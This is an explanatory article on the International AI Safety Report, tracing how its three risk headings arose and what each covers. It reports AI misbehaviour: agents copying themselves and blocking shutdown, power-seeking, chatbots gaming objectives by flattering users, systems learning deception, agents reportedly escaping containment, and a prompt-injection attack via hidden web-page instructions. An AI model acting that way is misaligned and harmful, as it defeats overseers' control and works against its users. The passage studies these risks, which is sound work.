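# The International AI Safety Report's three risk categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

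## What the report is and what its three categories mean

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. Since the interim edition of May 2024, the report has sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control, a scenario in which people can no longer control an AI system, under malfunctions, along with invented facts and faulty code.

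### Who asked for it and who writes it

The project began at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there, including China and the United States, agreed to support a review of the science on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models at the time, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. The summit chair's statement, the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited contributors to summarising existing research and barred them from making policy or regulatory recommendations. The bar on recommendations still applies to the 2026 report.

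Bengio wrote in a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the report's design. Governments have less control over the text than this comparison may suggest. Under the rules in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair takes advice but makes the final decisions on the scope, the members of the writing group, and the content, including the wording.

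The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, researchers who give the writers direction and advice. Those for the 2026 report include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who hold very different views on how dangerous AI is. The writing team has just over 30 members, but the "over 100" experts that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count also include the advisers and the panel.

The Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts of the report but does not write it. National governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate its members, who meet at least twice for each report. For the 2026 report they gave only technical feedback, and the panel endorses no particular policy. After publication, members share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list. The secretariat, which handles administration,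 is based in the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with further staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio works. It collates the panel's comments and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for readers in government.

When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat look for consensus, and if they find none, the Chair decides. A member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, and the interim report has a page of "Differing views" for this. Having a nominee on the panel therefore does not mean that a government endorses the report, and all the editions carry a disclaimer saying so. Bengio and the writers are responsible for the whole text, including the choice of the three headings. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the interim and 2025 reports but is not among the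 countries named in the 2026 report.

### The editions

There have been three main editions, each timed for an international summit on AI, and two shorter updates.

| Edition | Published | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 2025 report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | none |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | none |
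| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, 16–20 February 2026 |

The interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, had 75 contributing experts. Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, had 96 and is officially the first full edition, so the 2026 report is the second.

The organisers added the Key Updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, by Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

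A newer, separate body with a similar name, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its report has seven subject areas and is not part of the series described here, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the panel's work.

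### General-purpose AI

The series covers only general-purpose AI. The interim report gives the fullest definition, which starts by distinguishing models from systems. A model, such as GPT-4, is the mathematical core. A system, such as the ChatGPT app, combines one or more models with other components into something people can use.

A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system counts as general-purpose if it contains such a model or a specialised model derived from one. The tasks can all be in a single field. For example, the 2026 report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can use such models for many different purposes.

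General-purpose AI is different from both "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence". Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results, and the series discusses its risks only as supporting evidence. Artificial general intelligence is a possible future system that would equal or surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition of general-purpose AI requires much less than that, and many existing systems already meet it.

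### Three headings, three different questions

*Malicious use*, which the 2026 report also calls "misuse", covers cases where someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In voice-clone fraud, for example, a criminal feeds recordings of a person's voice to an AI tool, generates a message in that voice, and phones a relative or colleague to ask for money. The AI has not malfunctioned, because it produced the voice it was told to produce. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

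*Malfunctions* are cases where AI fails, or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, even though its user intends no harm. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents, receive a convincing citation to a case that never took place, and put it in a brief. This has happened, and the 2026 report lists it among documented "hallucinations", meaning false or misleading output that an AI system presents as fact.

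*Systemic risks* come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. For example, a profession can shrink if most firms, rather than just one, replace their copywriters with chatbots, even if no user means harm and the chatbots work well. The International AI Safety Report cites one study which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. It also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, so the example illustrates the category but does not prove a trend.

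The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act use "systemic risk" in nearly opposite senses. In the Act, the term means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. In the glossary of the 2026 report, systemic risks arise from the ways in which AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classes the same danger as malicious use.

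The three categories use different criteria. Malicious use depends on what a person intended, malfunction on how the AI behaved, and systemic risk on the scale of deployment. Because these criteria are independent, a single event can easily fall into two categories.

Prompt injection clearly involves both malicious use and a malfunction. An attacker hides instructions in a web page. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing or sending messages) reads the page for its user, the hidden instructions make it act against the user's wishes. The 2026 report discusses prompt injection in a box in the section on reliability, with a cross-reference to the section on cyberattacks.

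Systemic risks can also overlap with malfunctions. If many banks and hospitals rely on the same few AI systems, one bug could bring down many of them at once. A bug is a malfunction, but the 2025 International AI Safety Report classes this danger as a systemic risk because its seriousness depends on how many organisations share the faulty system.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and present them as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. But the report still has to put its main discussion of each risk somewhere.

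### Loss of control and misalignment

The 2026 report defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot reach, keep pursuing a goal of its own, and block each attempt to shut it down. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some find them implausible, while others take seriously the possibility of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

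The loss of control described above is *active*, meaning that AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the *passive* form, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, even though no system resists them. The 2026 report's section on loss of control covers the active form, and a footnote refers readers interested in the passive form to the pages on human autonomy, which come under systemic risks.

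Misalignment is different and far more common. An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A "goal" need not imply a mind; the 2026 report's glossary describes misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce misalignment. In the first, developers set a goal that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In the second, the developers' examples are sound, but the system learns the wrong goal from them. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the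 old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, and nobody could have known this from its performance in training.

Misalignment concerns what a system is disposed to do, and it doesn't by itself cause people to lose control of the system. For example, an agent that runs to the wrong corner of a game is misaligned but endangers no one. According to the 2026 report, loss of control would also require that the system have the capabilities to undermine human control and that people deploy it with enough access to do damage. Current systems lacked those capabilities in February 2026, according to the report. That assessment may be out of date, since Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*) that companies' AI agents had in recent months escaped containment and launched cyberattacks contrary to instructions.

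### Why the place of a risk matters

Which category includes loss of control matters even though the report says the categories overlap, partly because headings reach more readers than the text beneath them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 220 pages and 1,451 references in the 2026 report, and most people will read only a summary. Bengio's blog post on the interim report lists the risks in three lines, one for each category. The full line for malfunctions is "product safety issues, bias, loss of control". Readers have to go to the interim report itself to learn that product safety issues and bias were then well-documented problems, while loss of control was a hypothetical future scenario.

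Readers may also infer from the headings who should handle each risk, though the editions don't state this. A ministry that divided the report among its staff by chapter would probably send malicious use to the people who deal with crime and national security, malfunctions to those who handle product standards, and systemic risks to its economists.

People respond to a malfunction by testing the product harder and repairing the fault. Much of what the 2026 report offers against unreliable AI is of this kind, such as training on difficult inputs, checking answers against a database, and trying a system out in a closed environment before release. Its measures against loss of control are partly different. They include monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment, building safeguards that hold up even when the AI tries to undermine them, and considering whether there should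 be rules on the access and permissions that AI systems receive.

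## From the Bletchley summit to a three-part scheme, November 2023 to May 2024

The British government planned the Bletchley summit, which commissioned the report, around two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. It thought other forums should deal with bias and mass automation. Six months later, the interim report instead grouped 13 sections on risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control was the last of three risks under malfunctions, after product functionality issues and bias.

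### The summit's two kinds of risk

The 31 October 2023 version of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction listed misuse and loss of control as the risks the meeting would address. Misuse meant that new AI capabilities might help a bad actor carry out, for example, a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control meant risks from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". The government added that it did not wish to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but considered existing international and domestic processes better suited to addressing them.

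The 28 countries at the summit and the European Union used the same pair of risks in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict. The harm could be serious or even catastrophic, and "either deliberate or unintentional". The Declaration mentions fairness, privacy and bias in an earlier passage on AI in daily life, but not in the paragraph on frontier AI.

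So the governments were already sorting frontier risks by intent, and they had put loss of control on the unintended side.

The summit's discussions were wider than this. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries cover four sessions on risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The summary of the session on society contains some of the strongest language of the day, describing known frontier AI as posing "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The more cautious summary on loss of control states that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. It adds that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and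 mentions a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise, but recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. Malfunction in the everyday sense had no session of its own. It came up in a list of more ambitious policies for later meetings, which included a suggestion that governments could set standards for how often an AI system may fail or surprise its users.

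### Who chose the headings

The commissioning documents do not prescribe the three categories. In its statement of 2 November 2023, the UK Government promised a review with a "narrowly defined scope", covering the latest research on frontier models, and listed no types of risk. The rules it published on 1 February 2024 contain no list either, but call for comprehensive coverage of the risks from whichever AI systems fall within the scope. Even with a narrow choice of systems, this leaves room for much more than misuse and loss of control, which may partly explain how two kinds of risk became 13 sections.

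Under the rules, the Chair made the final decisions on scope and content. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that the Expert Advisory Panel initially shaped the scope and later gave feedback on the full draft. He also wrote that the UK Government had agreed that the scientists writing the report should have "complete independence". According to the executive summary, the experts writing the report, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". The writing group had 16 members. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead writer, and Sören Mindermann of Mila was the scientific lead.

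This makes it clear who was responsible for the scheme, but none of these documents names the person who proposed the three categories. Panel members may have pushed for broader coverage when they shaped the scope, or the writers may have arrived at the headings while drafting.

They give no reason for the choice either. The executive summary presents the three categories without explanation. The introduction to the risk chapter defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and distinguishes it from a "cross-cutting risk factor", a condition that contributes to several risks. The chapter then turns directly to malicious use. Bengio's blog post on the interim report lists the headings and their contents without explaining them. The 2026 report gives the scheme a general purpose, to analyse different mechanisms of harm, but that purpose would justify many other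 ways of dividing the subject. Roel Dobbe, a researcher in system safety, later complained that the selection process had not been described.

### Three earlier schemes

The writers could draw on several published classifications. Three are especially relevant, either because they resemble the interim report or because of the people involved.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, wrote that the prevailing approach was to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. Accidents were harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both then affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thought this division focused too much on the last step before the harm, whether that was a person misusing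 the technology or a system failing.

They proposed adding a "structural" perspective. Technology can do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if it works properly and nobody misuses it. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as its builders intended. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war.

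Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the idea to describe both how AI can change the structure of society and how existing structures can make AI more dangerous. AI can favour big companies, replace workers or make personal data easier to collect and sell. It could also make a country's nuclear missiles easier to find, which would put pressure on that country to escalate early in a crisis. Their example of existing structures making AI more dangerous was an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking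 of cutting the self-driving unit.

This scheme does not name loss of control. Its definition of an accident seems to cover at least the active form, since an AI agent that blocks its own shutdown is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did mention bias, which they called "accidental algorithmic bias".

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside took a different approach in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They were interested only in how AI might lead to catastrophe, and they named four sources of risk, each with its own type of cause:

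| Source of risk | Type of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen |
| AI races | Environmental or structural | Competition rushes armies or companies into giving AI decision-making powers |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Inadequate safety in an organisation leads to a catastrophic accident |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI pursues undesirable goals without regard for people |

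Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside distinguished organisational accidents, where the fault lies with the people and procedures around the AI, from rogue AIs, where it lies in the goals the system itself pursues. They named two ways an AI could go rogue. In "proxy gaming", a system does well on a stand-in for the real goal at the expense of the goal itself, and in "goal drift", its goals change over time. They therefore treated active loss of control separately from accidents, and covered the passive form under AI races, as a "slippery slope to human disempowerment".

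The UK government's own scheme came four months later in *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper of 25 October written to inform the summit. It listed individual risks under three headings: "societal harms", "misuse" and "loss of control". Loss of control therefore had the same rank as misuse, and it included both the passive and the active form. The government noted that the two forms could combine, because a system that already has a lot of control can more easily gain more.

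The UK government wrote that, to actively reduce human control, an AI system would need both a disposition to do so and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition might come from unintended goals or from a bad actor who instructs the system to, for example, preserve itself. The second possibility fits badly with the Bletchley Declaration, which treats problems of control as unintended by definition.

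The government placed bias under societal harms, alongside labour market disruption and the degradation of the information environment. Even so, it remarked that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This is the closest any of the earlier schemes came to arguing for grouping bias with loss of control, as the interim report does. On this view, a hiring tool that marks down older applicants and an agent that resists shutdown have the same basic fault, although the agent is far more dangerous.

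The discussion paper had no heading for ordinary failures. It covered invented facts twice, as a limitation of the technology and as a threat to the information environment. It listed models' tendency to fail in unfamiliar situations among the cross-cutting risk factors.

### What moved

The table shows where each scheme puts the same kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | UK government, October 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 |
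|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Unintended failures | Accidents | Organisational risks | No heading | Malfunctions |
| Harm through wider social and economic change | Structure | AI races, in part | Societal harms | Systemic risks |
| AI that undermines human control | Not named | Rogue AIs | Loss of control | Malfunctions |
| People ceding control to AI | Not named | AI races | Loss of control | Malfunctions, as a contributing factor |
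| Bias | Accidents, in passing | No heading | Societal harms | Malfunctions |
| Competitive pressure to neglect safety | Structure | AI races | Cross-cutting risk factor | Cross-cutting risk factor |

All four schemes have a category for deliberate harm, and it changed little between them. The interim report calls it "malicious use", as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside do. The only real difference is that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "misuse" also includes unethical uses of AI without malice.

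The interim report split the idea of structure between systemic risks and cross-cutting risk factors. Most of AI's effects on society went under systemic risks, which has sections on three of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples (jobs, market concentration and privacy) but not on their nuclear example. Society's effects on AI went under the cross-cutting risk factors, where Bengio lists the incentive for developers to release products quickly, possibly with less thorough risk management. In the report's terms, the Uber crash would probably be a malfunction that a cross-cutting factor had made more likely. This is a sensible way to record both kinds of effect, but a reader who looks only at the three main headings will miss society's effects on AI.

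The report also split up the British government's "societal harms" category, classing labour market disruption as a systemic risk and bias as a malfunction. Market concentration, previously a cross-cutting factor, became a systemic risk. The report added sections on the environment, copyright and the "AI divide", the concentration of AI research and development in a few Western countries and China.

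Both of the 2023 schemes had kept active loss of control separate from accidents, but the interim report put it in the same category as faulty products. Only Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions would also group the two together, though they had not discussed loss of control.

### Resemblance and influence

The interim report shares some text with the British discussion paper. Both open with the same sentence about a technological revolution, which also appears in the introduction to the summit. Both warn, in almost the same words, that AI may use manipulation tactics for which people are unprepared, because human defences come from "the influencing attempts of other humans". Their sentences on language models that direct laboratory robots also match closely. Each document has a section on "dual use science risks", with one part on current capabilities and another on projected ones. Both passages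 on bias give job recruitment, financial lending and healthcare as high-stakes settings, although the interim report puts bias in a different category.

This overlap is too great to be a coincidence, so the interim report must have drawn on the discussion paper or on a source common to both. Its division into risks and cross-cutting risk factors, including technical and societal factors, very likely has the same origin.

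Several people also contributed to both the discussion paper and the interim report. Bengio was one of the paper's eight outside reviewers, and three of the others, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid, became senior advisers to the report. The reviewers only provided comments, however, and the UK government stated that the paper did not represent their views. Other contributors to the report had chaired roundtables at the summit. Yi Zeng, who chaired the one on unpredictable advances, became China's nominee on the report's panel, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the one on society, became a senior adviser.

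The link to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is more direct, since Mazeika was one of the interim report's 16 writers and the secretariat thanked Hendrycks in the acknowledgements. But if Mazeika argued for a separate category for rogue AIs, the report did not include one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three headings match the interim report's most closely, but their connection to it is the weakest. The secretariat thanked the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe had directed in 2019. That is little evidence that they influenced the report, particularly as the division into misuse and accidents was already common before they wrote about it.

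The writers could also have reached the same three headings without copying anyone. The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes deliberate from unintentional harm, and adding a category for harms from the spread of AI as a whole produces something very close to malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control would then fit under malfunctions, because the governments had described it as unintended. This is an inference from the wording, and no published statement by Bengio or the writers confirms it.

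Loss of control may also have been placed under malfunctions for diplomatic reasons. Some experts considered it implausible, and a separate heading would have given it the same rank as all malicious use, from fraud to cyberattacks. Listing it third among the malfunctions kept it in the report without asking those experts to accept that ranking. But this is a guess, and the documents from these six months are equally consistent with the writing group wanting a short table of contents.

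## The interim report of May 2024: what went under each heading

Chapter 4 of the interim report covers four kinds of malicious use, three malfunctions and six systemic risks. It ends with cross-cutting risk factors that belong to none of the three categories. Only the malicious use category has an introduction, and the glossary contains none of the three terms. Readers have to rely on a sentence or two in the executive summary for the meaning of "malfunction" and "systemic risk".

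### Malicious use

The four sections on malicious use cover fake content that harms individuals, disinformation, cyber offence, and "dual use science", meaning here research that could also help someone make weapons. Bengio noted that some of these dangers might not have been serious at the time, but the report included them to give a comprehensive overview.

The best-documented danger was fake content, such as scams and pornographic deepfakes. In one sample of email accounts, "novel social engineering attacks" rose by 135% between January and February 2023. Researchers linked the rise to the spread of ChatGPT, though the only evidence mentioned is the timing. On disinformation, one study found that three rounds of conversation with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20%, and that the effect lasted up to two months. Propagandists might use the same persuasive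 power to spread false beliefs. But some experts thought propagandists' main difficulty was reaching a large audience, which AI-generated text doesn't solve.

The sections on hacking and biology were more tentative. The AI systems of early 2024 could break into a highly insecure website but could not carry out attacks that required planning over many steps. Few studies had tested whether AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more than an internet search would, and their results were mixed. The interim report did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, because there was too little research.

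The section on cyber offence also covers the risk that AI coding assistants introduce security flaws by accident. No one intends harm in that case, so it is a malfunction, and the section on product functionality describes much the same problem.

### One sentence for three malfunctions

The executive summary introduces the second category by stating that even when "users have no intention to cause harm, serious risks can arise" from the malfunctioning of general-purpose AI. It adds that malfunctions can have various causes and consequences, but it does not define "malfunction". The category could therefore include almost any harm that an AI system causes when its user does not intend harm.

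The interim report puts three risks under malfunctions, but they have little else in common. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's invented citation has misunderstood what the product can do. A language model that describes women as warm and men as role models in reference letters may be accurately reproducing patterns in its training data. An AI agent that stopped people from switching it off might be pursuing its goal competently.

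### Product functionality issues

Product functionality issues arise when people are confused or misinformed about what an AI system can do. They may then expect too much of it, or use it for something it does badly. The problem may lie in the software itself or in its advertising, testing or instructions.

The interim report classifies these failures with a table that Raji, Kumar and colleagues published in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They started with a database of over 800 incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalists, selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a supposedly AI or data-driven technology had failed and caused harm, and grouped these by cause. The right-hand column below summarizes each type in plain language.

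| Type of failure | Subtypes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | No AI system could do the job, such as detecting criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Design failures; implementation failures; missing safety features | The developers designed or built the product badly |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues; failure under adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | The product cannot cope with conditions in the real world |
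| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | The seller gives a false impression of what the product can do |

The interim report lists the first subtype as "Conceptually Possible", which must be a misprint. Bengio also uses "impossible" more loosely than Raji and colleagues, to mean a task that a particular system cannot do. For example, language models could not discuss events after the end of their training until developers let them retrieve information from databases. The table also includes failures under attack, in which someone intends harm, though not necessarily the user.

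The main example is GPT-4's score on a simulated American bar exam, 298 out of 400, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed in the top 10% of test takers. According to Bengio, some lawyers used the model in their work because they trusted this result, and they faced severe professional consequences for its errors, including inaccurate citations.

The percentile was misleading because it compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July and were retaking it. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports Martínez's corrected figures, which place GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test takers and the 62nd of first-time test takers. On the essays, it ranked lower, at the 48th and 42nd percentiles. Lawyers could have learned little from even a correct percentile about how often the model made up precedents.

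Other failures appeared only in real use. Coding models did well in careful tests but could introduce critical bugs into real software. Some language models had trouble with negation and could confuse advice to do something with advice not to do it, although research suggested that more capable models did better. Bengio considered general-purpose AI harder to vet than narrow AI because developers cannot easily define or restrict what people will use it for.

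Raji and colleagues called the fear of people losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", because it assumes that the industry can already get AI systems to carry out clearly stated objectives. In their view, many products did not work well enough for loss of control to be the main worry. The interim report's section on loss of control comes a few pages after their table but does not cite this objection, although Deborah Raji was one of the report's writers.

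### Bias and underrepresentation

Bengio calls an AI system's decision biased if characteristics such as gender or race skew it. Bias can come from the training data, from developers' choices, or from releasing a flawed system too early. Researchers had found racial bias in commercial facial recognition and in systems that underestimated the medical needs of patients from marginalised groups. Hiring tools that learn mostly from younger workers' CVs may undervalue older applicants' experience.

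Several of these systems were narrow AI, which the interim report included because bias research already had a long history. That history made the evidence on bias much stronger than the evidence on loss of control, but less of it concerned general-purpose AI.

Underrepresentation means some people are largely missing from the data. Training data for language models was overwhelmingly in English and came mostly from digitised books and the internet, which left out oral traditions. Most sign language datasets covered American Sign Language. Researchers had recently built datasets for six African sign languages, which Bengio called a modest step.

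Developers had no complete remedy for bias. A common way to improve a model is to have people rate its answers and then train it to produce answers they would rate highly. But this can also teach the model the raters' biases, and some studies found that it made models more politically biased. Unlike ordinary debugging, reducing bias also requires developers to decide which associations in the data are useful knowledge and which are undesirable, because a biased model may be working just as its training would lead one to expect.

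### Loss of control

The interim report defined loss of control as possible future scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. The definition does not require the agents to resist human control, so it covers both passive and active loss of control, which the 2025 report later separated.

Bengio traced the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It had become more prominent because some researchers now expected sufficiently advanced agents sooner.

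One technical cause is that AI systems can "game" their objectives. For example, widely used chatbots adjusted their stated views to match the user's, regardless of the truth, because this earned better ratings in training. There was some evidence that more capable systems game their objectives more, since they can find more ways to reach them. But better training and oversight had made some newer models easier to control. Bengio concluded that it was unclear whether future systems would be easier or harder to control.

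The interim report also cites mathematical work on power-seeking, which models idealised agents that choose the best plan for a given goal. More resources usually help an agent achieve its goal, and an agent that is switched off can do nothing further. The best plan for many goals therefore includes gathering resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding deactivation, even if the goal has nothing to do with power and the agent neither dislikes people nor values its own survival.

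Most of these results assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals their systems learn. Philosophical research by J. D. Gallow suggested that a random goal would not lead to all of these behaviours. Bengio found only weak support for power-seeking under more realistic conditions, from one mathematical result and some early experiments. In some case studies, AI systems had also learned to create false beliefs in others without being told to, because this helped them achieve a goal. The mathematics was a reason to investigate the risk, but it could not show how likely real systems were to behave this way.

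Other causes are social. People may give AI systems more and more critical responsibilities because automation saves money or they have come to rely on it, and this makes oversight harder. The interim report mentions decisions in government, the military and the courts. The pressure to delegate was thus already among the causes of loss of control in 2024, although it is hard to call it a malfunction when a ministry hands its decisions to a system that works well.

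Bengio also mentioned "a more extreme case", in which some actors had expressed interest in developing uncontrolled agents on purpose, and cited *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Someone who deliberately released such an agent would probably be a malicious user, but the interim report mentions this possibility only under malfunctions.

Some capabilities would make loss of control more likely, including finding and exploiting software flaws, persuading people, automating AI research, and spreading and adapting without help. The section refers readers to the pages on hacking, disinformation and dual-use science for details of what systems could do in some of these areas. The same skills therefore matter for both malicious use, where a person directs them, and malfunctions, where the AI system itself does.

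The consequences need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. But some researchers had described scenarios in which advanced AI agents cause catastrophic harm, especially if people get in the way of their goals.

In May 2024 experts broadly agreed that known general-purpose AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. They disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. No accepted method existed for estimating its likelihood or predicting when the relevant capabilities might arrive. Bengio added that if the risk turned out to be large, resolving it could require fundamental progress in AI safety, which might need many years of preparation.

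Several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio pointed out that this statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research on the risk.

### Systemic risks

The table gives one piece of evidence or one scenario from Bengio for each of the six systemic risks.

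| Risk | Main concern | Evidence or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | AI could displace workers faster than new jobs appear | AI could affect an estimated 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones |
| Global AI divide | A few Western countries and China do most of the research and development | American institutions produced 54% of large language and multimodal models in 2022 |
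| Market concentration and single points of failure | Critical sectors may come to depend on the same few models | Several banks that rely on one model might make the same mistake at once |
| Environment | Training and running AI uses more and more energy and water | The largest training runs of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity |
| Privacy | AI can leak personal data or help people find it | Researchers extracted entire training examples from models |
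| Copyright | Developers train models on copyrighted work, often without consent | About 60% of popular datasets in a leading repository had wrong or missing licence information |

AI may help workers as well as replace them, so an affected job is not necessarily lost. Many economists expected modest effects on the wider economy over the following decade, while others expected substantial effects within five to ten years. Bengio calculated that if the energy consumption of the largest training run continued to triple each year, it would reach 90 terawatt-hours by the end of the decade, more than half of what all American data centres used in 2022.

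Privacy and copyright do not fit the systemic category very well. A model used by a single hospital could leak a patient's record, and a developer could copy a novel into its training data before anyone had adopted the model. The privacy section also covers people using AI to track others or search stolen data, which is malicious use. The interim report seems to use "systemic" partly for social and legal problems that fit neither of the other headings.

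The section on market concentration also discusses bias, because organisations that adopt the same model are all exposed to its biases and bugs.

### Cross-cutting risk factors

The chapter's last part describes seven technical and four societal risk factors. Most of the technical ones concern how little developers can guarantee about their systems. General-purpose AI had too many uses to test them all, methods for assessing risk were immature, and developers could not prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in every situation. Bengio wrote that scientists' understanding of the systems' inner workings was more like their understanding of brains or cells than of aeroplanes. Faults could also spread quickly because a new product might reach a huge number of users at once, as when ChatGPT gained over 100 million within two months.

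The last two technical factors are unintended goals and the development of agents that need little human oversight. Much of what might cause active loss of control is therefore covered outside the malfunctions category, where loss of control itself appears. This makes sense because a system with an unintended goal can also flatter its users or give them bad advice. But someone who read only the part on malfunctions would miss the fuller account of misalignment and the evidence on how fast agents were improving. In a few months, agents' accuracy had risen 2.2-fold on one difficult benchmark and 7.1-fold on another, compared with strong GPT-4 baselines, though they remained unreliable at long tasks.

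The societal factors are competition between developers, regulation that lags behind the technology, a lack of transparency that makes legal liability hard to establish, and the difficulty of tracking how people use AI.

### The recorded dissents

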